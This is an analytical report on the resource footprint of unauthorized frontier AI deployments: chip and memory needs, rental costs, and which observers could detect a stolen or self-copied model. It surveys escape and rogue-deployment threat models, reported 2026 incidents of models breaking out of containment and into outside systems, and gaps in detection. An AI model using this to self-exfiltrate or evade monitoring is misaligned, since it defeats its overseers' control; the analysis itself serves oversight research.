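# The resource footprint of an unauthorized frontier AI deployment and how visible it is

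## What is an unauthorized deployment, and who might notice it?

An unauthorized deployment is a running copy of an AI model that the model's developer has not approved. A thief, an insider at the company, or the model itself may have started it. A stolen model that sits on a disk leaves hardly any trace after the theft, but a running model needs chips, electricity, a network connection and money for as long as it works. These resources make up its footprint. Other people usually sell, own or meter at least some of them, so in principle one of those people could notice the deployment.

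### What it takes to run a copy

A large language model is mostly a file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Anyone who has the file can run the model without the developer's permission. Running a trained model to get output is called inference. The model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about four characters of English, and a computer has to do a new round of arithmetic with the weights for each token the model writes. Ordinary processors are far too slow to do this for a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), so operators use accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's B300 GPU.

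Many large models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters, called the active parameters, for each token. This saves a lot of arithmetic but no memory, because the next token may need different parameters, so the whole model has to stay loaded.

A replica is one complete copy of the model, loaded on hardware and answering requests. It can serve many agent sessions at once, much as one web server handles many visitors. Each session is a continuing stream of work with its own context and tools. The number of agents at work can therefore be far larger than the number of replicas.

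A thief who took only a model's weights would still have to find or write the software needed to run it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on dangerous model abilities, counts a replica as functional only if it has the weights, the application code and the runtime environment. The application code passes requests to the model and connects it to its tools. The runtime environment is the system software that lets a program use the accelerators.

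Someone then has to keep the deployment running. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, lists what a model would have to do without human help: earn money, acquire computing resources, install and maintain copies on new systems, and adapt when circumstances or security measures change. A human thief would have to do much the same. The software problem only has to be solved once, but the need for hardware and the bills recur every month, which gives outsiders a chance to notice something.

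Someone can also obtain a model's abilities without touching its weights, through distillation, which means sending the model a great many queries and training another model on the answers. US agencies warned in September 2026 that six China-based AI firms had run large distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation produces a new model with its own weights, which runs with its maker's approval. This is a different problem from an unauthorized deployment, even if the original developer objects to the distillation.

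### Who would run it, and on whose machines

Three kinds of operator are worth keeping apart: a state, a criminal group, and the model itself.

A state has money and time, and it can put the hardware on its own soil, where foreign cloud providers and banks have little or no view of it. A criminal group has to make a profit, which gives it a reason to use other people's hardware. Criminals already do this. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes attackers who built an AI agent to hijack models that their owners had left exposed, then used those models to steal login details and mine cryptocurrency. The attacks combined stolen inference, which is using a victim's account, access key or exposed model server to run AI at the victim's expense, with cryptojacking, which is using someone else's computers or cloud account to mine cryptocurrency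 without permission. Neither crime requires the weights of a frontier model, so these cases are evidence about a closely related offence, not about unauthorized frontier deployment itself.

The third operator is an escaped AI agent. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) tried to profile such an agent the way security analysts profile a hacking group, by its identity, capabilities, infrastructure and victims. Much of the usual method fails because the agent has no associates to map and no ideology from which to guess a motive, and it might gather resources in hours where a human campaign takes weeks or months. Investigators would still have a link to the laboratory that built the model, though that link gets harder to establish as the agent moves onto its own infrastructure. Bollinger and colleagues accept that the profile is extrapolation, since they had no confirmed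 case to test it on. They use words like "intent" as working terms, without claiming anything about what goes on inside the system.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) also distinguishes AI worms that people release on purpose from agents that copy themselves on their own initiative. It expects such agents to face extra barriers, since the UK AI Security Institute has reported no spontaneous attempts in its tests.

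A replica uses the same amount of memory and power no matter who operates it, but the operator affects where the money comes from and the choice of host. There are four kinds of host to consider.

| Host | Whose hardware it is | Who stands closest |
|---|---|---|
| Rented cloud | A cloud provider's, for a fee | The provider, and the payment firm that handles the fee |
| Hijacked machines | The victims', without their knowledge | The victims' network defenders |
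| Owned hardware | The operator's | The electric utility, and payment firms at the time of purchase |
| A data centre that already runs AI | The data-centre owner's, without the owner's consent | The owner's own staff |

Hijacked machines can be a few powerful servers or a botnet, a network of compromised devices under one operator's control. The last row includes the developer's own data centre, where the weights are already stored.

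Bollinger and colleagues argue that as models gain more from extra computation when answering, theft of the weights matters less and what an agent does with access to a hosted model matters more. Such an agent could run on requests to commercial providers, without its own copy of the model. They therefore conclude that network traffic to the few companies that serve frontier models is the most reliable place to look.

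That seems right for an agent that gets its inference from a provider. But in that case the provider is running the replica, holds the logs and can close the account. An operator that runs the weights on its own accelerators sends no such requests, so the best detection point on their list would miss it. Their analysis also finds that less is visible from outside as an agent moves from cloud hosting to a fully local machine. Deployments that use stolen weights are therefore harder to see, though they may well be rarer.

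### What has happened so far

Headlines in 2026 used "escaped" and "rogue" for quite different events. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) sorts them into four types. Breaking in means gaining access to a system the AI has no right to enter, as any hacker does. Breaking out means getting past the limits of the environment in which the developer placed the AI. In a full escape, the model's weights run on hardware the developer does not control. In the fourth type, which Sourbut calls insider infiltration, the AI does unapproved work inside the organisation that hosts it, without needing to leave.

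OpenAI's models did the first two in the incident reported in ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026). Sourbut, writing in October, treats the other two as hypothetical, "but perhaps nearby".

Nothing public since then has changed that. Miner (2026) reviewed the year's headlines in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, published on 30 November, and found one model that exploited a hole in its containment, one badly configured evaluation, one case in which a host machine trusted an AI coding tool too far, and one controlled study with a decoy target. In none of these cases did a model take its weights and set itself up elsewhere. Strictly speaking, the famous incidents of 2026 were misbehaviour by approved copies. An unauthorized deployment in the sense used here would be one of Sourbut's last two types, or theft by humans.

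Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* distinguishes external from internal rogue deployments by where the model runs. In an external one, someone or something takes the weights out of the data centre, runs them on other hardware and can then retrain the model to remove its safety training. In an internal one, the model runs inside the laboratory's own data centre, for example because an agent doing AI development there starts copies of itself outside the approved channels. Redwood Research considers the internal version underrated.

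METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against security measures. If this conclusion is wrong, it probably understates the risk, because any of the companies could have left the exercise silently before agreeing to disclose anything, and METR held back a few unflattering claims that it thought weakly supported or irrelevant. The conclusion is also nine months old, and METR expected the robustness of such deployments to rise substantially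 within months.

These deployments are hypothetical in the sense that no case is publicly known, which is less reassuring than it sounds. A state running stolen weights in its own data centre would have no reason to announce it, and an internal deployment would be visible, if at all, only to the company, which would be embarrassed by it.

### Three sizes

How visible a deployment is depends on its size, so the rest of this report uses three sizes as reference points. The single server has 8 current accelerators, the number in a standard AI server. The single rack has 72, which Nvidia connects so closely that software can treat them almost as one machine. The large cluster has 10,000, or about 139 such racks.

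The rack is nine times as large as the server, and the cluster is nearly 140 times as large as the rack. A well-funded start-up could plausibly rent the server or the rack without attracting attention, but the cluster is an industrial installation that needs a suitable building. METR's terms "small" and "highly robust" do not translate into chip counts, so its finding does not refer specifically to any one of the three.

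### Noticing a load and recognising it

Suppose the machines are running. An observer has to do two things before anyone can act: notice the load, and recognise it as unauthorized. Visibility is the chance that a given observer does both, so it is a product:

visibility = (chance of noticing) × (chance of recognising, once noticed)

A high first factor is worth little if the second is near zero. If an observer notices nine such loads in ten but recognises only one in twenty of those it notices, visibility is 0.9 × 0.05, or 4.5%. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

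In the summer of 2026, the two steps happened at different times. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) records that the AI platform Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected an autonomous attack, and that OpenAI revealed only days later whose models were behind it. As the security company Sophos recounts in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* (2026), Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in which a model could conceivably have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which Claude had broken into the real systems of outside organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic had full logs and every reason to care, but it looked for such incidents only after another company's disclosure. The dwell time, which is the gap between the start of an intrusion and its discovery, was about three months for the earliest incident.

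Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. This is the base rate, the share of all observed cases that are really unauthorized. When the base rate is low, even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a cloud provider has 10,000 customers, one of them running a stolen model, and uses a test that catches 99% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. The test will very likely flag the customer with the stolen model, but it will also flag about 100 innocent ones. Someone would have to check every alarm, though only about 1% would be real.

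Five observers might be in a position to try:

- The cloud provider knows which customer rented which accelerators and for how long. It may also run know-your-customer checks, in which a supplier verifies who a customer is before or during service.
- The utility meters the electricity. A meter reading shows that a building draws power and has nothing in it about which model the chips are running.
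- The network defender, who guards an organisation's systems, can watch connections and the volume of data that moves over them.
- The payment firm can see who paid whom, and how much.
- The data-centre owner can compare what the machines are doing with the list of jobs it has approved.

To recognize a load as unauthorized, someone has to know what was authorized, and for a frontier model that is mainly the developer. An outside cloud provider may see a customer's accelerators running at full capacity for weeks, but legitimate use can look the same.

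Bollinger and colleagues, who interviewed 14 specialists from security, open-source investigation and AI safety, found no institution that combines network, financial and procurement signals to watch for loss of control. The companies that hold the relevant records, chiefly cloud providers and sellers of model access, do not monitor for AI risks. One of the signs the researchers consider most valuable is a system that makes unexpected outside connections or replicates across infrastructure. They rate its feasibility as low for outsiders and high for anyone with regulatory access. Verma writes in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (3 December 2026) that the laboratories moved quickly to tighten containment after the summer's incidents, but that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what the models can do.

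## How much hardware does it take to run one copy of a frontier model?

Running one copy of a frontier model requires enough accelerator memory to hold the whole model. The remaining memory limits how many agent sessions that copy can serve at once. Kimi K3, the best-documented model near the frontier, needs at least one server with eight current accelerators.

### The memory arithmetic

The memory a replica needs is the sum of two parts:

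memory = (total parameters × bytes per parameter) + (sessions × working memory per session)

A model's parameters are the individual numbers in its weights. Developers traditionally store each one in 16 bits (two bytes), but many now compress them to eight or four bits, which is called quantization. Each halving of the bits halves the memory needed for the weights and usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

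The working memory holds intermediate results for the text already in a session, so the model does not have to recompute them for every new token. In a conventional design, this memory grows with each token. An agent that has spent hours on a large software project may be storing results for hundreds of thousands of tokens.

The formula uses the total parameters even for a mixture-of-experts model, because the whole model has to stay loaded. In most layers, such a model has a large set of blocks, called experts, and a small router that selects a few of them for each token. Kimi K3 has 896 experts and uses 16 for each token, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), the model's launch post from vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. Simultaneous sessions use different experts. If the router chose at random, 100 sessions writing one token each would together use about five-sixths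 of the experts in a layer.

An operator could in principle leave the experts on a disk and fetch them on demand, but each token would take several seconds, because K3's active parameters take up roughly 50 GB at four bits and a fast drive reads about 10 GB a second. With the whole model in accelerator memory, vLLM reached 118 tokens a second for a single user.

### A worked example: Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI published K3's weights in July 2026. The model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion (about 4%) are active for each token, and a context of up to a million tokens. It also reports a score of 67.5 on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, against 70.0 for Claude Fable 5 and 73.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores make K3 a fair stand-in for a closed frontier model in ability, but they don't show whether it is similar in size.

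Most of K3's parameters take four bits, or half a byte, each. At that size, all 2.8 trillion would take 1.4 TB. The cloud company Hyperstack measured the actual files at 1,560.94 GB, about 11% more. The files are larger because some parts of the model stay at 16 bits and the four-bit format needs an extra scale factor for every small block of numbers.

Eight B300s have 2,304 GB of memory in total, or 288 GB each. Spheron (2026), another cloud company, calculates that the weights leave 743 GB free, but vLLM's developers write that K3 "can barely fit" on such a server. Their recipe, *Kimi-K3* (2026), lets the program use only 95% of the memory, which cuts the free space to about 630 GB. All the sessions have to share that space with the temporary results of the computation.

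K3's design fits more long sessions into this remainder. Of its 93 layers, 69 keep a working memory of fixed size, and only 24 keep one that grows with the text. Each fixed-size memory takes about as much room as a growing one would after a few thousand tokens, which is negligible in a million-token session. A session of that length therefore needs only about a quarter of the working memory it would need if the memory grew in all 93 layers. A closed model with a more conventional design could serve fewer long sessions on the same server.

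With older chips the count goes up, because each has less memory.

| Accelerator | Memory per chip | Chips for one replica of K3 | Total memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 288 GB | 8 | 2,304 GB |
| B200 | 192 GB | 16 | 3,072 GB |
| H200 | 141 GB | 16 | 2,256 GB |
| H100 | 80 GB | 32 | 2,560 GB |

Eight B200s have 1,536 GB of memory, about 25 GB less than the weights alone take up, so vLLM requires 16. For the H200, vLLM lists two eight-chip servers as sufficient, while NVIDIA's guide, *Kimi-K3*, uses 32 chips per replica. vLLM does not list the H100 as suitable for K3, but Hyperstack ran the model on four H100 servers. A defender who watches only the newest chips would miss a deployment on H100s.

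These are the minimums for running the model. vLLM's recipe recommends more than one server for production traffic. By memory alone, the single server can hold one copy of K3, the single rack can hold nine, and the large cluster can hold 1,250.

The newer Kimi K3.1 Pro needs no more hardware than K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more post-training, the stage that follows a model's basic training on text. The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists the same 2.8 trillion parameters. More training changes the parameters' values but not their number, so a model can improve and still need the same server.

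### How large are the closed models?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their frontier models. Outsiders have mostly estimated them from the models' speed and price, which requires guesses about the hardware and leaves an uncertainty of at least a factor of two.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) instead estimates a model's size from how well it answers questions about obscure facts. A model cannot work out a fact such as the year a minor university opened, so it has to store it, which takes parameters. Li put 1,400 factual questions, in seven tiers of obscurity, to open-weight models of known size, fitted a line relating score to size for 89 of them, and used that line to estimate the sizes of closed models from their scores. Among mixture-of-experts models, factual knowledge tracked total parameters more closely than active parameters, which is useful here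 because the total determines how much memory the model fills.

The first version of the paper estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. Thompson, who keeps a table of model sizes, recorded a 90% interval of 3.2 to 28.7 trillion for that estimate.

Benjamin and Lawrence then reran Li's code with two corrections in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, and estimated about 1.5 trillion parameters for the same model and 1.1 trillion for Claude Opus 4.7.

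Most of the difference comes from how wrong answers were scored. Li subtracted a point for each one. Small models guess a lot, so their scores on the harder tiers fell below zero, and Li's code raised every negative tier score to zero, although the paper said that it didn't. This lifted the average of the smallest models from about −0.39 to 0.05, but that of the largest only from 0.51 to 0.57. The line fitted to the scores became flatter, so a slightly better score implies a much bigger model. An extra 0.1 in score multiplies the estimated size by about 4.8 on Li's line, and by about 2.3 if negative scores are kept. The effect is worst for the models people care about most, because any estimate above 1.6 trillion parameters, the size of the largest open model on the line, is an extrapolation.

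The other correction removed 131 questions with ambiguous or wrong reference answers. One was which country Cape Simpson is in, with "Greenland" as the reference answer, but there are also Cape Simpsons in Alaska and Antarctica.

Benjamin and Lawrence rightly warn against treating 1.5 trillion as the true size, and take the drop as evidence that the method is unreliable. A commenter on their post objected that the scoring rule is arbitrary with or without the floor, and that the floor made the line fit better. Removing the floor did cut the share of variation that the line explains from 92% to 82%.

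Li has since revised the paper to drop the penalty for wrong answers, filter the questions, and report ranges of about a factor of three in either direction instead of single estimates. The revision also treats the results for heavily safety-trained models as lower bounds, because a model may refuse a question it could have answered correctly. Li still considers it plausible that several closed models are larger than the largest open model in the sample.

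The table below shows how many B300 servers are needed across the disputed range of model sizes, with 95% of the servers' memory in use. The four-bit column uses K3's ratio of file size to parameters, and the last column assumes one byte per parameter. The servers counted can hold the weights, but in some rows they have little memory left for sessions.

| Assumed size | Origin of the figure | Weights at four bits | Servers at four bits | Servers at eight bits |
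|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 trillion | Benjamin and Lawrence | 0.8 TB | 1 | 1 |
| 2.8 trillion | Kimi K3, known | 1.6 TB | 1 | 2 |
| 9.7 trillion | Li, first version | 5.4 TB | 3 | 5 |
| 28.7 trillion | Top of the interval in that version | 16 TB | 8 | 14 |

So the dispute matters less for detection than it might appear from the headline numbers. A single rack has about 20.7 TB of memory, enough for the largest estimate at four bits per parameter, and two racks would be enough at eight. Under any estimate in this range, an operator would need the large cluster only to run a great many copies or to train a model.

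Those who expect much larger models might reply that GPT-5.5 is no longer OpenAI's best. That's true, and its successors could be bigger. But size doesn't reliably rise with ability. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, from a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet around 400 billion, roughly a tenth of the size of the older GPT-4. (Li's first version gave GPT-4o 720 billion, so the two methods disagreed about that model too.)

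### What fits on one or two accelerators

If Epoch AI's estimates are right, either of those two models, which were among the best of 2024, would fit on a single B300 at four bits per parameter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would take about 220 GB of the chip's 288 GB of memory.

Models of that standard can already do harm. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, cites experiments in which Claude 3.5 wrote targeted phishing emails as persuasive as those of human experts. Several open models of about 32 billion parameters have since overtaken it on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, though these votes measure ability only loosely. A model of that size stored at four bits per parameter takes under 20 GB of memory, which a good gaming computer can hold.

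Puri, a researcher at RAND, estimated how much computation an attacker would need for harmful campaigns using models below 30 billion parameters. He broke historical cases of disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes into the texts, images and audio clips each would require, and measured the computation needed to generate such items on an Nvidia V100, an old data-centre chip. He then ran simulations that varied uncertain quantities such as post length and model size. Ten V100s provided more computation than the upper bound for every campaign he studied, and he put the second-hand price of such a cluster at "mere thousands of dollars".

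He also compared the campaigns with ordinary work such as transcribing customer calls, detecting spam and predicting protein structures. Each of the legitimate workloads needed more computation than any of the campaigns, so a limit on computing power low enough to restrict the attackers would also restrict many ordinary businesses.

The estimate shows that the hardware would suffice, but Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved that models this small can carry out the campaigns. If they can't yet, he expects them to be able to soon, because the model size needed for a given benchmark score fell about tenfold in a year across more than 5,000 open models. He also admits that some of that fall may come from developers tuning their models to the tests.

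These campaigns use models that are free to download, so nobody needs to steal one. They mark a lower bound on the footprint of harmful AI use, and a footprint that small gives a utility or cloud provider hardly anything to notice. A stolen frontier model needs at least several of the newest accelerators on almost any estimate of its size, and using one makes sense only for work that the free models can't do.

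### How long does a stolen model stay ahead of free ones?

That advantage doesn't last long. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies when a publicly available closed model first reached each major open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Several earlier flagship open models were two to six months behind at launch.

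Other measures mostly give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months for general ability in the first part of 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found 4.4 months for the length of task a model can complete. The gap is larger for cyber abilities, which matter more to many thieves. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that figure for GLM-5.3, the top open model on Epoch AI's cyber index. Public benchmarks may also understate the gap. An earlier comparison across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on.

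A criminal group that steals a model already on sale therefore gains a lead of a few months, some of which will pass before the copy is running. Once the lead ends, the group could download an equally good model without the risk. An unreleased model would be worth more, because Raschka's dates start from public release and the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A state might also want the weights to study or retrain them. The comparison with free models hardly applies to a model that copied itself, because an equally able free model would not be a copy of it.

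A few months can still matter a great deal in security. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. If someone stole a model with strong hacking abilities, defenders would lose that time and might not know it.

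## How much work would it do, and what would it cost?

A single server running Kimi K3 can run about seven coding agents at once and rents for about $35,000 a month. The single rack can run some 250 agents for about $315,000 a month, and the large cluster could run about 35,000 for roughly $44 million a month. These figures assume well-tuned software and agents that are never idle. A real operator could easily pay several times as much per agent.

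### Why one agent costs nearly as much as many

To produce a token, a chip has to read the weights from its memory and do arithmetic with them. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, starts from the simplest case, a single chip running a model that uses all its parameters for every token. One round, in which every session gets one new token, takes

time per round = max( p × N / B , 2 × N × b / C )

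N is the number of parameters and p the bytes per parameter. B is the memory bandwidth, the number of bytes the chip can read each second, and C is the number of arithmetic operations it can do each second. The batch, b, is the number of sessions in the round. The factor of 2 is there because each parameter needs one multiplication and one addition per token. The formula takes the longer of the two times because the chip can read and calculate at the same time.

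Only the arithmetic depends on the batch. The chip reads the weights once per round whether it serves one session or a hundred, so further sessions are free until the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. That happens at a batch of

b* = p × C / (2 × B)

A B300 reads 8 TB a second and can do 13,500 trillion four-bit operations a second, according to *NVIDIA B300* by SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm. At half a byte per parameter, b*, the batch size at which computation takes as long as reading the weights, is about 420. Serving one session at a time therefore takes about 420 times as much chip time per token as serving a full batch.

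Mixture-of-experts models need even larger batches, because sessions that use different experts share less of the reading. Erdil estimates the share of experts that a batch uses as

share of experts read = 1 − (1 − 1/s)^b

where s is the number of experts divided by the number active for each token, which is 56 for K3. Seven tokens at once use about 12% of the experts in a layer, and 171 tokens use about 95%. The reading grows eightfold while the output grows 24-fold. K3 also does arithmetic with only a twenty-seventh of its parameters for each token, so its arithmetic catches up with its reading only at a batch of around 11,000. A single server doesn't have the memory for anything like that many long sessions.

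The chips must read each session's working memory separately. Erdil's example is Mistral Large 2, a conventional model with 123 billion parameters. With 100,000 tokens of context, the chips must read 36 GB of working memory for each new token, so with more than seven sessions they spend more time reading working memory than reading the weights. The effect is smaller for K3 because most of its layers keep a working memory of fixed size.

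Splitting a model across several chips divides the reading and the arithmetic, but the chips then have to exchange intermediate results several times in each layer. With the batch set at b*, Erdil's formula becomes

time per round = L × r × t × 2(√n − 1) + p × N / (n × B)

for n chips, L layers, r exchanges per layer and a delay of t for each hop between chips. The first term grows as the operator adds chips and the second shrinks, so some number of chips gives the fastest possible model:

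n = ( p × N / (L × r × t × B) )^(2/3)

Erdil estimates that Llama 3 70B, an older open model, reaches its maximum speed of 234 tokens a second on 26 H100s. Adding more chips would slow it down. An operator with 10,000 accelerators could therefore run many agents at ordinary speeds, but couldn't use all the chips to run a single extremely fast one.

Erdil checked the simple formula against commercial providers' speeds and prices in 2024, and it was right to within about a factor of two. The full model also accounts for long contexts, mixture-of-experts designs and limits on network bandwidth. It still didn't match the performance of the best Llama 3 70B provider until Erdil included speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one round. When the large model accepts 80% of the guesses, this can roughly halve the time per token.

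Measurements of K3 also show the trade-off between speed and cost. In SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* (2026), each chip handled 7,855 tokens a second when every user received 30 tokens a second, but only 2,027 when every user received 200. Each token cost almost four times as much at the faster speed, so an operator who accepts slower agents can run more of them on the same hardware.

### Seven agents or 171?

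In August 2026, a GB300 handled 8,047 tokens a second and a B300 handled 6,083, both at 50 tokens a second per user, according to SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* (2026). The chips are closely related, but the B300 comes in servers of eight and the GB300 in Nvidia's 72-chip NVL72 rack.

These totals are much larger than the amount of text the model writes. The benchmark replays 393 recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the original text replaced by synthetic tokens. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology* gives the median request as 142,016 tokens of input and 444 of output. An agent resends its whole history with each request, and the server already holds nearly all of it in a cache. In the larger collection from which SemiAnalysis chose the sessions, 99% of input came from this cache. Only about 0.3% of the tokens in a median request are new output, so 6,083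 tokens a second per chip includes roughly 19 tokens of new output.

By November the GB300 NVL72 rack was far ahead of the B300. At 76 tokens a second per user, SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T — B300 vs GB300 NVL72 performance per dollar* lists about 171 concurrent sessions for the GB300 NVL72 and about 7 for the B300. The two figures cover different numbers of chips, which SemiAnalysis doesn't state, so they don't show that the GB300 is 24 times as good.

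SemiAnalysis puts the cost of a million tokens at $0.14 on the B300 and $0.036 on the GB300, with chips that cost their owner $2.26 and $2.31 an hour, respectively. Dividing the hourly cost by the cost per million tokens gives about 4,500 tokens a second for each B300 and 17,800 for each GB300, or about four times as many.

K3 needs at least eight B300s, so the seven sessions presumably ran on one server. In that case, each session accounted for about 5,100 tokens a second, nearly all of them cached input. At the same rate per session, 171 sessions would need about 49 GB300s. A second comparison, SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T — B200 vs GB300 NVL72*, supports the method. It lists about 13 sessions on B200s. If they shared 16 chips, the minimum for K3, each accounted for about 4,900 tokens a second. It also lists 220 sessions on GB300s at a slightly lower speed, which would need nearly 60 chips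 by the same method.

The GB300 figure covers most of a rack. A full rack could run about 250 sessions at 76 tokens a second, while 72 B300s in nine separate servers could run about 63 sessions at that speed.

A session here is one live agent client, which may start several subagents. If the median request is typical, each client averages about 16 output tokens a second, roughly a fifth of the speed at which it receives text while the model is writing. The average is lower because the client also spends time waiting for tools to finish and for the model to read new input.

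Erdil's formulas plausibly explain the rack's advantage, since one large group of sessions shares the reading of the experts better than nine small groups do. But in August the GB300 was only 32% ahead at 50 tokens a second per user. The B300's cost at about 75 tokens a second was also $0.14 per million tokens then, so all of the change since August came from engineers working out how to use the rack.

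### What the hardware costs

Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) lists the median posted price of a B300 in early November 2026 as $9.32 an hour on demand and $5.02 with a reservation. In October, Thunder Compute (2026) found that suppliers' on-demand prices for the same chip ranged from $7.10 to $17.80 an hour. Six dollars an hour is a reasonable round figure for a customer who commits for some months but has no special bargaining power.

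An owner pays much less. SemiAnalysis puts the cost for a very large buyer at about $2.30 an hour, including the server, electricity, data centre space and the cost of capital. A group that buys one server would pay more, and any owner has to pay most of the money upfront.

The table uses a 730-hour month. It applies B300 prices to all three scales because SemiAnalysis estimates that the cost of owning a GB300 is within 3% of a B300's.

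| Price per chip-hour | Single server | Single rack | Large cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.30 (large owner's cost) | $13,000 | $121,000 | $17 million |
| $5.02 (reserved median) | $29,000 | $264,000 | $37 million |
| $6.00 (reference price) | $35,000 | $315,000 | $44 million |
| $9.32 (on-demand median) | $54,000 | $490,000 | $68 million |

The cheapest possible deployment of a stolen model larger than K3 would cost more than K3's. At four bits per parameter, a model of 9.7 trillion parameters needs three servers, or about $105,000 a month at $6 an hour. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) says it uses K3 as a stand-in because K3 is in the same size range as Claude Fable 5, but it gives no source for the size of Anthropic's model.

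Someone with enough money might still be unable to rent the chips. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that on-demand capacity sold out for every type of chip. When SemiAnalysis tried to rent 64 H100s or H200s, half the suppliers it asked had none left. Some large suppliers had stopped renting out single servers, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September.

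The shortage had eased by November, but not by much for the newest chips. Sarı could confirm that a B300 was available for only 10% of listings, against 30% for the H100. (Many suppliers don't publish their stock, so the true share may be higher.)

Posted prices are a poor guide to the cost of the large cluster. Most rentals, by value, are made under negotiated contracts, and SemiAnalysis describes four- or five-year deals in which an AI laboratory rents 24,000 to 48,000 GB300s. An order for ten thousand chips is smaller, but the customer would still have to negotiate it rather than rent by the hour at a listed price, and the supplier could probably rent the same chips to a company it already knows.

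### What one agent costs

Dividing the monthly cost by the number of agents gives the following, with GB300s in the rack and the cluster.

| | Single server | Single rack | Large cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents at 76 tokens a second | 7 | about 250 | about 35,000 |
| Monthly cost per agent at $6 an hour | $5,000 | $1,260 | $1,260 |
| Monthly cost per agent at $2.30 an hour | $1,900 | $480 | $480 |

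A rack costs three-quarters less per agent than a server. The cluster costs the same per agent as a rack because it consists of 139 racks. If an operator built the cluster from ordinary eight-chip B300 servers instead, it could run only about 9,000 agents, at $5,000 per agent.

At $6 a chip, the single server costs about $6.90 per agent-hour. Umans.ai, a small provider that describes its first week with the model in *Kimi K3 from day zero*, charges $15 per million tokens of output and $0.30 per million of cached input. At those prices, an hour of the same agent's work costs about $6 before any charge for new input. Someone who rents one server to run K3 therefore pays about as much as an ordinary customer and also has to do all the maintenance. The rack is cheaper, at about $1.70 per agent-hour.

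So a small operator wouldn't run stolen weights to save money on inference. The operator would have to want something that no provider sells, such as an unreleased model or one without its safeguards. The calculation is different on hijacked machines, where the victim pays the bill.

Whether seven agents are many depends on the job. They could write far more phishing emails than a criminal group could use, but they might not be enough for research. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October. A fully loaded single server handles about three billion tokens a day, which would cost a little over $1,000 at umans.ai's prices, again not counting new input. The server would therefore probably not meet the needs of even one such researcher. The rack could support about 15, and the large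 cluster about 2,000.

This comparison is rough. If OpenAI's models cost more per token than K3, $2,400 buys fewer tokens and the same hardware would support more researchers. But it gives some sense of how much hardware an AI system would need to do AI research at a useful scale. One server supplies less AI than a single employee of a leading laboratory uses, and the rack supplies roughly enough for a small team. Only something like the large cluster would compare with the research staff of a big laboratory.

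### Why a real deployment would cost more

Rent is due whether or not the agents have work. If they are busy only a quarter of the time, each agent-month of useful work on the single server costs $20,000 instead of $5,000. A commercial provider can fill idle time with other customers' requests, but an unauthorized deployment can do this only by selling access, which makes more people aware of it.

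Bad software can be just as expensive. Umans.ai had K3 running within a day of its release, without early access or help from Moonshot AI. Its first setup used 16 B200s and could safely serve at most two agents. With four or eight, the working memory filled up and the sessions stopped making progress. Even at $6 per chip-hour, that comes to $35,000 a month per agent, seven times the figure for a well-tuned B300 server.

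The provider then tested a single B300 server. On a benchmark with shorter requests and no cached input, it produced 552 tokens of output a second for 16 simultaneous requests, compared with 368 for the pair of B200 servers. Changing one setting on the B300 server cut the longest pause between tokens from about 22 seconds to 1.26. Speculative decoding reduced output by 27% on the B200s with eight agents running at once. Erdil's factor of two depends on the large model accepting most of the guesses, and here it accepted about 4%.

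All this took a specialist company six days. An amateur might never get past two agents.

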